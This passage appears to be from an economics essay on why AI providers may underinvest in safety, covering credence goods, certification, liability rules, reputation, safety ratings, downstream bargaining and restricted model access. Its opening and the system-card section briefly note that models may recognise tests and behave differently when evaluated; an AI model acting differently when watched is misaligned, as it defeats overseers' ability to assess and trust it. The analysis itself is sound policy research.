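The largest harms may depend very little on how much a firm sells. A pathogen made with a model's help could spread around the world after a single successful attempt. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They also warn that tests before release may miss dangerous capabilities, since models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

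How much lower sales would protect outsiders depends on how rare successful attackers are. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Suppose each user independently has the same small chance p of causing a catastrophe alone. With n users, the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table compares 700 million users with half as many.

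| Chance that any one user causes a catastrophe | Probability with 350 million users | Probability with 700 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 29.5% | 50.3% |
| 1 in 100 million | 97.0% | 99.9% |

Halving the number of users halves the risk in the first row, as it would for ordinary pollution, but barely reduces it in the last row. So restricted output protects least when the model is most dangerous. The calculation also overstates the benefit of restricted output, because it assumes that people excluded by a high price are as likely to attack as those who remain.

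Some dangers do not depend on how many customers a model has. Thieves who copied a model's parameters could run it without the provider's safeguards, and a model could do harm during testing, before anyone had bought it. These risks depend on how many dangerous models exist and how well their developers guard them. If four developers each had an independent 2 per cent risk of such a theft, the chance of at least one theft would be 7.8 per cent. Having fewer developers would reduce that risk, but a high price for access to their models would not.

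Suppose instead that the harm is 0.15(1 − s) in total, however many units the firm sells. The firm behaves as before, with sales of 0.5 and safety of 0.05, and the harm is again 0.143. The safety shortfall at those sales is also the same, and six-sevenths of it is due to the harm the firm ignores. But cutting the price to zero, while keeping the firm's quality and safety fixed, now adds no harm. At the social optimum, everyone has the product, safety is 0.25 and total harm is 0.113, so society no longer has to accept more harm in exchange for wider access.

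Buchanan's objection to charging the firm also no longer applies. When harm doesn't depend on sales, charging the firm for it gives the firm no reason to sell less, as long as the product is still worth releasing. In this version of the example, a firm that paid for all the harm would keep its sales at 0.5 and raise safety to 0.2, and total benefit minus all costs would rise from 0.298 to 0.313. In the version where harm grew with sales, the same charge lowered total benefit minus all costs to 0.266.

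## Safety that buyers cannot observe

In the example with quality and safety, buyers knew how safe the product was and paid for the protection they valued. Buyers often don't know how safe a product is, and a provider can then hardly charge for making it safer.

### Before purchase, after use or never

Economists sort goods by when buyers can judge them. Buyers can judge a search good, such as a shirt, before they pay. They can judge an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, once they have consumed it. They may never be able to judge a credence good, such as a car repair. A driver often can't tell whether the part a mechanic replaced was worn out.

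Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, argue that many AI services are partly credence goods, because a fluent answer can be wrong in ways that a layperson never discovers. But buyers can observe some kinds of AI safety more easily than others. A free trial shows how often a model refuses harmless requests and whether an agent asks before it deletes a file. Heavy flattery and frequent small errors become apparent with use, at least to someone looking for them. Confidentiality is closer to a credence good, because customers will probably never find out if a contractor reads their conversations. Safeguards against requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks are also closer to credence goods, because ordinary customers have no reason to test them. Much of the safety that protects outsiders is therefore hard for buyers to observe and of little value to them.

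Even when buyers can see failures, they learn little from rare ones. *Products Liability* (Geistfeld, 1997) compares an injury risk of 1 in 10,000 with one of 2 in 10,000. Suppose these are risks per use, and a buyer initially thinks a product is equally likely to have either. After 1,000 uses without an accident, the buyer should put the probability that it is the safer product at only 52.5 per cent. An accident on the first use would raise the probability that it is the more dangerous product to only two-thirds.

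The provider can learn much faster by pooling its customers' experience. In a million uses, it would expect about 100 accidents from the safer product and 200 from the less safe one, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Pooling works only for accidents that someone reports, and fraudsters don't report successful fraud.

### What a seller does when nobody sees its care

Suppose a safeguard costs a provider $2 per customer and spares each customer $5 of expected harm. Customers who could see it would pay up to $5 more, and the provider would gain up to $3 per customer. If they can't see it, the provider saves $2 per customer by leaving it out. Customers expect this and pay no extra, so the safeguard isn't built even though no one is deceived. Daughety and Reinganum (2010), in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, give the general result: a firm that pays no damages takes the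 least care it can when neither buyers nor courts can observe any care beyond that minimum.

If firms could prove their safety credibly and at no cost, every firm would end up doing so. The safest firm would disclose first to show buyers that it was careful. Buyers would then assume the silent firms were less safe, which would lead the next safest to disclose too, and so on. When disclosure is costly, the less safe firms stay silent. Daughety and Reinganum report that a duty to disclose can discourage firms from gathering information. An AI provider that had to publish every dangerous capability it found might look for fewer of them.

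A high price can also signal safety. A careless firm with lower costs loses more profit on each sale that a high price drives away. If the careful firm's price is high enough, the careless firm would rather sell its product cheaply as the less safe one than imitate the careful firm. But the careful firm then has to charge more than it would if buyers could observe safety, so fewer people buy the safer product.

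### A certificate that only some users understand

A preprint by Zhang and colleagues, which has not been peer reviewed, examines what happens when proof exists but many buyers can't use it. Two firms each choose between a basic model and a more reliable one. The reliable model reduces each user's losses from errors by v. It is also slower, which lowers its value to users by ℓ. It costs c more per user to serve and has a fixed development cost of F.

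A firm with the reliable model can pay for truthful certification, such as an audit. At the start, a share λ₀ of users can act on evidence of reliability, and certification increases that share. The rest choose by price, speed and habit, though they also benefit if the model they buy is reliable. Firms choose quality and certification first, then set prices. The parameter t measures how strongly users prefer one provider for reasons unrelated to quality, such as a familiar interface.

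If certification that adds x to the share of users who understand costs kx²/2, neither firm gains by leaving the basic model when

F ≥ kB² / (2(9tk − v²)) − t/2, where B = 3t − c − ℓ + λ₀v.

The right-hand side is the extra profit from being the only reliable provider, before the development cost.

In an invented example, there are a million users, v = $20, ℓ = $2, c = $2 and t = $10. Initially, 20 per cent of users understand the evidence, and k is 60 when costs are measured in millions of dollars. A firm that switched alone would spend $432,000 on certification and raise the share who understand to 32 per cent. It would charge $12.80 while its rival charged $9.20, and it would win 54 per cent of the market. Its profit before the development cost would rise from $5 million to $5.4 million, so it would not switch if development cost more than $400,000.

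The table assumes a development cost of $2 million. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Models on sale | Profits of the two firms | Gain to society compared with two basic models |
|---|---|---|
| Both basic | 5.0 and 5.0 | 0 |
| One reliable, one basic | 3.4 and 4.2 | 6.2 |
| Both reliable | 3.0 and 3.0 | 12.0 |

Both firms sell the basic model. One reliable provider would be better for society, because all of its customers would make fewer costly mistakes, including those who never understood the certificate. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap. With these numbers, the trap exists for any development cost between about $0.8 million and $8.2 million.

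If every user understood the evidence, both firms would build the reliable model. Each would then earn $3 million instead of $5 million, because competition would pass the benefit on to users. So in this example, the firms have no joint interest in a certificate that every user can understand.

Market power does not cause the trap. Doubling t makes users more attached to their provider and doubles the firms' profits when both sell the basic model, but it lowers the critical development cost only from $400,000 to about $385,000.

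The paper does not estimate how many users understand safety evidence, so it shows how a trap could arise but not that the AI market is in one. It also leaves out harm to people other than buyers. Certifying a safeguard that protected only those people would add little to what buyers would pay, even if every buyer understood the certificate.

### Misjudged risk under monopoly

Two years after his paper on monopoly and quality, Spence analysed markets where buyers misjudge a product's risk. In Geistfeld's summary, the seller spends on safety until another dollar would reduce the losses buyers expect by less than a dollar. If a safeguard saves buyers $5 but they think it saves $3, the seller won't spend $4 on it. If buyers overestimate the benefit, the seller provides too much safety.

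Market power need not make this worse. Geistfeld explains that a monopolist facing well-informed buyers supplies the same safety as competing firms would. Omitting a worthwhile safeguard lowers what buyers will pay by more than it saves, so the monopolist earns more by keeping the product safe and charging a high price. This requires that safety costs the same for each unit and that all buyers face the same expected loss, which rules out a Spence distortion.

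Buyers who underestimate a risk also buy too much of the product. This overbuying is a further loss in a competitive market, but it can help under monopoly, where sales are otherwise too low. *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power* (Polinsky and Rogerson, 1983) takes this difference into account when it compares three legal rules. Under strict liability, the firm pays for all harm to buyers. Under negligence, it pays only if it took too little care. Under the third rule, it never pays.

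The weekly-access example illustrates this result. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 per buyer and cuts each buyer's expected harm from $22 to $10, but buyers are unaware of any risk. The table shows the weekly number of buyers and the weekly total benefit minus all costs, first for competing firms that price at cost and then for a monopolist.

| Rule | Safeguard | Competition | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
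| Strict liability | Yes | 60,000; $1.80 million | 30,000; $1.35 million |
| Negligence | Yes | 70,000; $1.75 million | 35,000; $1.49 million |
| No liability | No | 80,000; $1.44 million | 40,000; $1.52 million |

Strict liability is best under competition because the price includes the remaining $10 of harm, so only people who gain from the product buy it. Under monopoly, negligence does better. A monopolist already charges a large markup, and strict liability adds the $10 to its costs, which raises its price to $70. Under negligence its price is $65 and buyers ignore the harm they bear, so they buy more, which brings sales closer to the right level.

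But the case for no liability is fragile. In this example, the safeguard is worth its cost only if the harm without it exceeds $20, and no liability beats negligence only if that harm is below about $22.80. If the harm were $40, no liability would yield $0.80 million under monopoly, the worst result of the three. Polinsky and Rogerson likewise find only that no liability may be preferable when market power is very large. Frontier providers have less market power than a monopolist, and many of the people they could harm are not buyers at all.

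It is unclear whether AI customers overestimate or underestimate the risks. Geistfeld describes two legal scholars who read the same psychological research, one concluding that consumers usually overestimate product risks and the other that they usually underestimate them. Both accepted that people overestimate risks brought to their attention. AI customers may therefore worry too much about widely reported dangers and too little about data leaks that get little publicity. If so, providers would have a commercial reason to spend on reducing whichever risks are in the news.

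Firms may have little reason to correct such errors. Scheffman and Appelbaum (1980), in *Product Reliability, Warranties and Producer Liability, and Advertising*, extend Spence's model by letting firms influence what buyers believe. In their basic model, truthful advertising about reliability is unprofitable for both competitive firms and monopolists, because buyers who learn that a product fails more often than they expected want a lower price or a better warranty. When buyers learn over time, however, their models suggest that a monopoly is more likely than a competitive market to correct the problem, plausibly because a monopolist keeps the benefit of teaching buyers to value safety, while a competitor shares it with rivals.

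### Reputation and future profits

Market power can also encourage care by giving a firm future profits to protect. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that product liability is often unwarranted for widely sold products, partly because market pressure to make them safe is relatively strong.

Suppose the provider in the weekly example expects to earn $1.6 million a week for three more years, or about $250 million, ignoring interest, and would lose half of that after a public failure. A safeguard that cuts the weekly chance of failure by 0.1 percentage points is then worth $125,000 a week to the provider, which would adopt it if it cost $100,000 a week. If the provider earned half as much per week, the safeguard would be worth only $62,500 a week, and it would not adopt it. A markup can therefore give a firm a reason to provide safety that buyers cannot observe, because a firm that only covers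 its costs has no future profits to lose.

That calculation assumes that the public traces every failure to the provider. If people trace only one in five, the safeguard is worth $25,000 a week to the provider, so it drops the safeguard. Failures are hard to trace for the same reasons that AI is a credence good. Zhang and colleagues expect reputation to be weak where users don't know whether they were served well. The flattery in the GPT-4o update was an exception, because users could see it.

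Customers who hear of a failure may blame AI in general instead of one company. A rival can win a customer by showing that its model solves a problem another model couldn't, but it can hardly prove that its model won't leak the customer's secrets, because leaks are rare for both companies. After a leak, the customer may therefore use less AI altogether instead of switching. Suppose a failure costs four equal providers a combined $200 million in future profits. The provider responsible loses $50 million and has no financial reason to consider the $150 million its rivals lose.

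Firms that share a reputation have a motive to publish safety research, since each suffers from the others' accidents. But each also has too little reason to pay for its own precautions. This problem is smaller for work whose results customers can compare directly, such as reducing mistaken refusals. When customers do switch to rivals, firms may take more care than would maximize their joint profit, as in Tsoy's model.

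Even with better-informed buyers, a provider's commercial motive to prevent catastrophes would be limited, because a firm can't lose more than everything it has. Suppose a safeguard lowers the weekly chance of a $100 billion disaster by one in a million. It is worth $100,000 a week to society, but at most $250 a week in protected sales to a provider with $250 million of future profits. The provider's commercial motive would be the same if the disaster were ten times as large. Real frontier providers are worth far more than this hypothetical one, so concern for their reputation may restrain them from causing quite large accidents. Their owners and employees may also fear a catastrophe for their own sake, but that motive doesn't depend on customers.

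### Comparing providers in 2026

Buyers can reward a careful provider only if they can compare how safe providers are. One source of information is the system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards, but the developer decides which tests to report. Results from two cards are comparable only if both firms ran the same test in the same way. Even then, a model may have recognised that it was being tested and behaved differently.

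Independent ratings grade firms on a common scale. The best known is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute says it wants to make safety practices "visible and comparable" and so create reputational pressure. The index's summer edition covers nine companies in six areas, including current harms, risk assessment and information sharing. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, seven researchers and governance experts set the grades from public data and what the companies told them, and no company received an A in any area.

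| Company | Score in summer 2025 (out of 4) | Score in summer 2026 (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 |

The earlier scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and the later ones from eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The three leaders kept their order, which suggests that the ratings are fairly stable. But a bank can learn little from the 0.38-point gap between the top two about which company's agent is less likely to expose its records. The scores combine technical risk assessment with matters such as governance and transparency, and, as eWEEK points out, they don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

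Missing answers make the comparison harder. Four of the nine companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI) did not respond to the institute's survey, NDTV reports. In the previous edition, three of eight did not respond, according to Fortune (2025). Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, none of which responded, as the companies with failing overall grades. They may have stayed silent because they had little to show, as the theory of disclosure would predict, or they may have scored poorly because the reviewers had less material to credit. Mistral told AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach of releasing open-weight models.

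Promises are also weak evidence if a firm can withdraw them. According to Axios, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. A buyer who had chosen one of these firms for its promise would have had to keep checking that the promise still applied.

The ratings are most useful for distinguishing companies that publish and explain their precautions from those that say little. They are much less useful for choosing between the leading three, or between two models from the same company. Customers with enough money can learn some of what the ratings miss by running their own tests, but they will mostly test for failures that would hurt them.

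## Effects on the businesses and users around a model

A travel agency that tests a model before building a chatbot on it will look for failures that would cost the agency money. The agency's customers, and those of every other business that uses the model, will depend on it without having chosen it. An ecosystem externality is an effect, good or bad, that a model provider's choices have on these businesses and users without anyone paying for it.

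Suppose safer training would save the agency $1 million in refunds and claims. If the agency pays the provider $1 million more for the safer model, the provider has an incentive to do any such training that costs less than that. If the agency pays only $500,000 more, the other $500,000 of the benefit is an externality, and the provider may skip training that would have been worth its cost.

### Whom the effects reach

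| Group | Possible harm | Possible benefit | What the provider can charge for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream firms | Refunds and lost customers after a chatbot gives wrong advice | Lower costs and new products | Part of the firms' gain, through fees |
| Their customers | A missed flight or a fee they did not owe | Lower prices and better service | Only what the downstream firm will pay on their behalf |
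| Other users of the model | Theft of data by a tool that someone else built | More tools to choose from | What the marginal user would pay |
| Outsiders | Failure of many services on the same day | Repairs to software that everyone relies on | Nothing |

When many products share one flaw, it can harm many businesses and users at once. Suppose 1,000 businesses each run a service on an AI model, and each model has a 1 per cent chance per year of a flaw that stops every service running on it. If each business used a different model and the flaws were independent, about ten services would fail in a typical year. If they all used the same model, no services would fail in most years, but all 1,000 would fail together in about one year in 100.

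The services average ten failures a year in total whether they use separate models or share one, but sharing can cause more harm because customers have nowhere to switch when every service fails at once. Suppose each failure costs the public $1 million while alternatives remain and $3 million when none do. The expected harm is then $10 million a year with separate models and $30 million with a shared one. No business considers the extra $20 million when it picks the popular model, because its own service is as likely to fail either way.

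Sharing a model also has advantages, because one repair fixes every product and a provider with many customers can afford more testing. In the example, the shared model would do no more harm than separate ones if better testing cut the chance of a flaw to a third of 1 per cent.

### The value of wider use

Some ecosystem externalities are good, which is a reason to release a model sooner or sell it more cheaply. A downstream firm may use the model to create a product that nobody could offer before, and its customers usually gain more than they pay. Its competitors also learn what works, so businesses that have never dealt with the model's provider can benefit too.

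These gains can change how much testing is best. In the weekly example at the start, a second week of testing prevented $4 million of harm and cost the provider and its buyers $2.4 million, so two weeks were best for society. That calculation left out the customers of downstream firms. If those customers would gain $2 million a week from products built on the model, the second week costs $4.4 million, which is more than the harm it prevents. The provider's own choice of one week is then right, but only by luck, since the provider ignored both these customers' gains and most of the harm.

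### Weyl's theory of platforms

A platform brings together groups that gain from each other's presence. An AI assistant that runs tools made by outside developers is an example, because subscribers gain from more tools and developers gain from more subscribers. The economist Glen Weyl worked out how a monopoly platform sets its prices in *A Price Theory of Multi-Sided Platforms* (2010). If the assistant has N subscribers, his result for the price it charges developers is

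platform's price = cost of serving a developer + markup − N × (marginal subscriber's gain from one more developer).

The best price for society is

best price = cost of serving a developer − N × (average subscriber's gain from one more developer).

The platform takes some account of how developers benefit subscribers, since it can charge more for a subscription when there are more tools. But it can raise the price only by what the marginal subscriber would pay for those extra tools. So Spence's distortion also applies to the effects one group of customers has on another.

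Suppose the assistant has a million subscribers, and one more tool is worth 10 cents a month to the average subscriber but 4 cents to the marginal one. The tool is worth $100,000 a month to subscribers in total, but the provider can collect only $40,000 of that. If attracting the tool's developer costs the provider $60,000 a month more than the developer pays, the provider won't do it.

Harm between users works the same way. Suppose some tools steal data, and reviewing new tools before release would cost $60,000 a month. The assistant has a million subscribers. Casual subscribers, who are closest to leaving, store little in it and would each pay 4 cents a month for the review. Others store years of correspondence there and would pay more, which brings the average up to 10 cents. Subscribers together value the review at $100,000 a month, but the provider skips it because it can charge only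 4 cents more without losing casual subscribers, which would bring in $40,000. If the subscribers closest to leaving were the most worried, the provider could instead review too much.

On this theory, a provider takes full account of an effect only if it can charge the people affected and the marginal payer values the effect as much as the average payer does. It can't charge outsiders, and it can charge the customers of downstream firms only indirectly, through what those firms agree to pay, which depends on how they bargain.

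### One provider and several downstream firms

Tsoy models that bargaining when several competing firms, such as travel agencies with booking chatbots, use the same provider's AI model. The agencies, not the provider, bear the cost of accidents such as wrong legal advice about cancelling a trip. Events happen in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. It bargains with each firm separately over the fee for using the model.
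3. Each firm decides how much further safety training to do with its own data.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and consumer demand then determines their prices.

The provider's training helps every firm, while a firm's own training helps only that firm. The firm's data suit its business better, however. Tsoy measures training by the amount of data and writes a firm's final level of safety training as

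firm's own data + (provider's data)^ρ,

where the transfer parameter ρ lies between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, 16 units of the provider's data do as much for a firm as 4 units of its own.

The fee splits a firm's gain from using AI instead of working without it, and the provider's share of that gain is its bargaining power. If the share is one half, training that saves a firm $1 million raises the fee by $500,000. The provider faces what economists call a hold-up problem, because it has already paid for the training when the bargaining starts and can't threaten to withhold it unless the firm pays in full.

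Suppose there are eight firms, each unit of data costs $1 million whoever collects it, and each firm wants a final safety level of 10. The firms pay a subscription, which in Tsoy's model covers the cost of serving them plus a fixed sum. The provider's safety level includes 1 unit that the model has before any extra training.

| | Provider's choice | Best for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's level | 4 | 16 |
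| What it is worth to each firm, in units of the firm's own data | 2 | 4 |
| Each firm's own training | 8 | 6 |
| Each firm's final level | 10 | 10 |
| Total cost of training | $67 million | $63 million |

The provider invests $4 million, a quarter of what would be best for the industry as a whole. Investing another $12 million would save the eight firms $16 million but raise the provider's fees by only $8 million. The firms would gain by jointly paying the provider to invest more, but each bargains alone, so nobody arranges the payment.

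In general, the provider's level as a fraction of the best one is

(bargaining power)^(1/(1 − ρ)),

as long as the firms pay by subscription and also do some training themselves. The fraction falls as the provider's data become more useful to the firms. With half the bargaining power, it is 42 per cent at ρ = 0.2 but only 3 per cent at ρ = 0.8.

Charging by the token increases the safety shortfall. The fee raises a firm's cost per sale, so the firm loses customers to its rivals, and each dollar the provider collects costs the firm more than a dollar. If the eight firms sell moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the provider's safety level falls from 25 to 17 per cent of the best level.

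The final level of safety is the same in both columns of the table. As long as the downstream firms also train the model, they make up whatever the provider leaves out, so the provider's underinvestment wastes money without causing more accidents. Underinvestment would be more dangerous where downstream firms couldn't make up the difference or had no reason to. A travel agency can teach its chatbot the cancellation rules, but it can't protect the provider's model from thieves, and it gains nothing by making the model refuse to help with weapons.

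In this model, a provider with all the bargaining power would collect the firms' whole saving through subscriptions and invest the amount that is best for the industry. Tsoy argues that competition from rival providers would lower the fees without changing investment in safety, because it would change how much each firm gains from the deal but not how that gain responds to training. This holds for a provider with a given number of customers. But if two providers each served half of the firms, the same formula would cut each provider's level of investment to a quarter, because each would collect half as many fees to cover the cost.

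The shortfall is certain only while the downstream firms also train. If the provider trains so much that they stop, its training can exceed the level that maximises the industry's profit, as it does with eight firms, substitutability of 0.5 and half the bargaining power. The provider can then sell each firm an advantage over its rivals, which is worth nothing to the industry as a whole. Its training is still below the level that is best for buyers and sellers together, because consumers gain from lower prices.

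### Overinvestment by downstream firms

The same competition for customers explains why downstream firms can do too much safety training by one yardstick. Tsoy finds that the pursuit of rivals' customers outweighs the neglect of consumers' gain from lower prices, so that firms invest more than is best for buyers and sellers, when

g² × (m − 1) + g > 2,

where m is the number of firms and g is how closely their products substitute for one another, from 0 to 1. With four firms and g = 0.9, the left-hand side is 3.33, so they overinvest. With two firms and g = 0.5, it is 0.75, so they underinvest. Two firms can never meet the condition. Three meet it when g exceeds 0.78, four when it exceeds 0.67, and ten when it exceeds 0.42.

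Firms that overinvest in this sense may still do little training. Suppose accident costs are inversely proportional to training and g = 0.5. Increasing the number of firms from two to eight then lowers each firm's final level of training by 28 per cent, because each firm sells less and so has less to gain from lower costs. The exception is when the provider's own training already exceeds what the firms want. The level of training that is best for buyers and sellers falls even faster.

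A smaller margin can also weaken a firm's motive to improve its product. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) studies a provider and two firms that fine-tune its model (train it further on their own data). When price competition lowers what these firms earn, they gain less from fine-tuning, and quality can fall. In this analysis, stronger price competition therefore helps consumers only when computing or preparing the data is expensive, while stronger competition over quality always helps them.

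Tsoy's measure of buyers' and sellers' surplus also leaves out catastrophes and uncompensated harm to consumers, such as a missed flight. An extension in Tsoy's appendix adds the harm to consumers. With four firms and g = 0.9, the firms go from investing too much to investing too little once the harm that training could prevent exceeds about 26 per cent of what the same accidents cost the firms. This assumes that training can remove all of that harm in the limit. For example, the firms invest too little if an accident costs an agency $1,000 and its customer an uncompensated $300. Harm to outsiders that grows with sales would have the same effect.

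The extension also includes an opposite effect. Safer models lower firms' costs, so firms sell more, which leads to more of the accidents that no amount of training can prevent. If these accidents cause most of the harm, counting that harm can lower the best level of training.

Tsoy's formulas are approximations for markets where firms have equal costs and AI lowers those costs slightly without driving any of them out of business. They apply better to a chatbot that saves a travel agency some staff time than to a technology that replaces travel agencies.

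### A safety minimum that lowers safety

In Tsoy's model, a weak legal minimum for the final product has no effect, because firms already exceed it. Laufer and colleagues find that such a minimum can make the product less safe.

In the simplest version of the economic model, revenue depends only on safety. The provider brings the AI model to some level of safety, and one downstream firm then raises it further. The two firms split the revenue in shares fixed before either invests. Each firm's cost rises with the square of its contribution, so doubling the contribution quadruples the cost.

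Suppose the model's developer and the downstream firm split the revenue equally, revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of its contribution to safety. Without regulation, each contributes 0.25, so the product's safety level is 0.50. The table shows what happens when a regulator sets a minimum for the downstream firm alone.

| Minimum | Provider's contribution | Final safety | Provider's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
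|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |

Without a minimum, the downstream firm adds 0.25 to whatever the provider contributes. If the provider contributed nothing, the product would reach only 0.25 and the provider would lose revenue. With a minimum of 0.49, the downstream firm has to raise the product to 0.49 or earn nothing, so the provider can stop contributing and still collect half the revenue from that product.

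A minimum backfires if and only if it meets two conditions.

- It is lower than the safety the product would reach without regulation.
- The provider earns more by contributing the least that will keep the downstream firm in business than by making its unregulated contribution.

For a minimum θ, that least contribution is the larger of zero and θ − √((1 − δ)rθ/c), where δ is the provider's share of revenue, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c is the downstream firm's cost coefficient. In the example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 backfires. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some minimum backfires whenever both parties receive part of the revenue.

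The version in which performance also sells gives Laufer and colleagues a similar result. Some minimum on the downstream firm alone, set slightly below the unregulated level of safety, backfires if for both parties

c_PS < the smallest of √(c_P × c_S), c_P × r_S/r_P and c_S × r_P/r_S.

The cost coefficients of performance and safety are c_P and c_S, the revenues from a unit of each are r_P and r_S, and c_PS measures how much working on one raises the cost of working on the other. If c_P and c_S are both 1 and r_P is twice r_S, c_PS must be below 0.5 to ensure that both parties would invest in safety as well as performance without regulation. If the market rewarded only performance, neither party would invest in safety voluntarily, so a required minimum could not reduce voluntary safety.

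Tsoy says the results differ because Laufer and colleagues assume quadratic costs and leave out competition and fee bargaining. The cost assumption changes how a downstream firm responds when the provider cuts back. In Tsoy's model, each unit of a firm's own training costs the same, so the firm makes up any shortfall from a fixed target. A minimum below that target therefore gives the provider no new way to shift work to the firm. With quadratic costs, the firm adds a fixed amount, even if a gap remains, and does more only if a minimum requires it.

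The timing of bargaining also matters. In Tsoy's model, the provider bargains after it has invested, so its fees fall if it leaves more work to the firms. In the other model, the provider gets the same share of revenue however little it does. Published prices for access to an AI model are more like the fixed share, while a contract negotiated by a large customer is closer to Tsoy's case.

The danger in practice therefore depends on whether downstream firms can fill a safety gap cheaply. A bank with its own engineers may be able to, but a small company that adds a chatbot to its website probably can't. Both models also assume that downstream work never reduces safety, but Laufer and colleagues note that fine-tuning for performance can undo a provider's safeguards.

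The backfiring result applies to weak minimums placed mainly on downstream firms and is not a reason to reject minimums in general. In the example, requiring the provider to reach a safety level of 0.50 and the final product to reach 1 would double safety and raise each party's profit from 0.188 to 0.250. Each would gain from the other's extra work, which it could not count on without the rule.

### Restricted models and the exclusion of rivals

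A provider can also protect outsiders by giving different customers different access. It might sell everyone a model that refuses to find weaknesses in software, and let verified security firms use a version that finds them. Offering separate versions is not always a way to charge keen buyers more.

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 security firms would each gain $50,000 a year from full access, or $50 million in total, but giving everyone full access would cause outsiders $200 million of expected harm a year. If verifying users cut the harm to $10 million and cost $5 million to run, restricted access would bring society a net gain of $35 million a year. Full access for everyone would lose it $150 million, and refusing everyone would bring nothing. Most of the benefit of restricted access would disappear if the provider admitted only a dozen firms, which would together gain just $600,000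 a year.

A provider may have a commercial reason to keep the list short. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a provider that sells access to downstream firms and also competes with them. Anthropic is in this position because companies such as Cursor build coding tools on its models while it sells its own coding tool, Claude Code. Economists call it vertical foreclosure when a firm uses its control of an input to weaken rivals that need it.

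The provider in Besanson's model weighs the customers it could win from rivals against the access fees it could lose. Suppose it earns $1 million a month in profit from the fees a rival pays to run a coding tool. Slowing the rival's service would lose the provider $300,000 of that but bring in $500,000 from customers who switched to its own tool, a net gain of $200,000. If the rival could easily move all its business to another provider, the whole $1 million would be at risk, and slowing the service would not be worthwhile. The incentive to slow a rival's service is therefore strongest when the provider earns a high margin on its own product, earns little from access, and has rivals that can't easily leave.

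Withholding a better model altogether can give the provider a longer-lasting advantage than slowing service. Besanson describes such a restriction with two numbers: the capability gap between the restricted model and the one on general sale, as a fraction of the restricted model's capability, and the share of paying customers who cannot use the restricted model. The provider's gain from foreclosure rises with each number as long as the other is above zero.

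Besanson's example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026 to about twelve partners under Project Glasswing, while selling Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone. Besanson puts the capability gap in cybersecurity at 0.25 to 0.40 and the excluded share at 0.95. Their product is 0.24 to 0.38, above the 0.2 at which Besanson thinks regulators should look more closely. The product measures only how much a restriction could hurt rivals, so it is the same whether or not the danger is real.

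To tell a safety restriction from foreclosure, Besanson proposes three requirements.

- The provider publishes its reason before the restriction takes effect.
- It admits everyone with a comparable legitimate need, including competitors.
- It publishes the technical conditions under which it will release the model more widely, and reviews them regularly.

Besanson concludes that Anthropic met these requirements in April 2026 because it had published a purpose, admitted Google and Microsoft, and committed to a broad release once safeguards were ready. Besanson recommends checking again at each release, since a restriction that begins as a precaution can remain after the danger has passed.

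The requirements are sensible, but a provider can still publish a true safety reason and benefit from applying it too broadly. Giving Google and Microsoft access is weak evidence that the provider treats smaller companies fairly, since they depend more on the provider and are easier to exclude. A better test is whether the provider's own products use the restricted model in a market where rivals' products can't, because that gives the provider an advantage whatever its motive.

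Regulators could also ask whether the restriction blocks more than safety requires. If a model is dangerous because it can break into computers, but is also better at accounting, a provider concerned only with safety would try to sell access to the accounting ability while blocking the hacking ability. The provider might have good reason not to, because users may find ways around the block, but it could then support that claim with test results.

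Slower or less reliable service is harder to detect than a closed list of partners. Besanson suggests spending several months sending identical requests through a provider's own product and through the access it sells to others, then comparing speed and errors. Before Opus 4.7 was released, developers complained that its predecessor had become worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to Mythos. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. A capacity shortage would have looked the same to customers. Besanson found no public evidence that Anthropic favoured its own coding tool.

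Besanson's model has one provider, so it overstates the temptation for a provider to favour its own products wherever rivals can switch to another provider. Its ranking of companies deserves little weight, because many of the inputs are judgements, as Besanson acknowledges, and the reported results do not follow from them. The paper reports that Google would give its own products service about 0.27 better than its rivals' on a scale from 0 to 1, but with the paper's values for Google, the formula can't produce a gap above 0.08.

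## Whether rivalry lowers safety

In Tsoy's model, downstream firms win customers from one another by having fewer accidents. Providers also compete to release first, and a provider can often release sooner by testing less, so its choice of release date affects safety. Rivalry could lead it to release earlier, but it could also give it a reason to wait and learn from a competitor's mistakes.

### The right liability for one provider

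For the single provider described at the start, which either releases a model at once or tests it first, the condition that Choi and colleagues give for a socially optimal choice can also be written as

uncompensated harm / liability = consumer surplus / profit.

Suppose a safe model earns the provider 40 in each period and gives consumers a surplus of 60, while an unsafe model causes harm of 1,000. The provider receives 40% of the safe model's total benefit, so the right liability is 40% of the harm, or 400, which leaves 600 uncompensated.

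The table shows how the provider's choice depends on its liability, if tests catch four in five unsafe models and both periods count equally.

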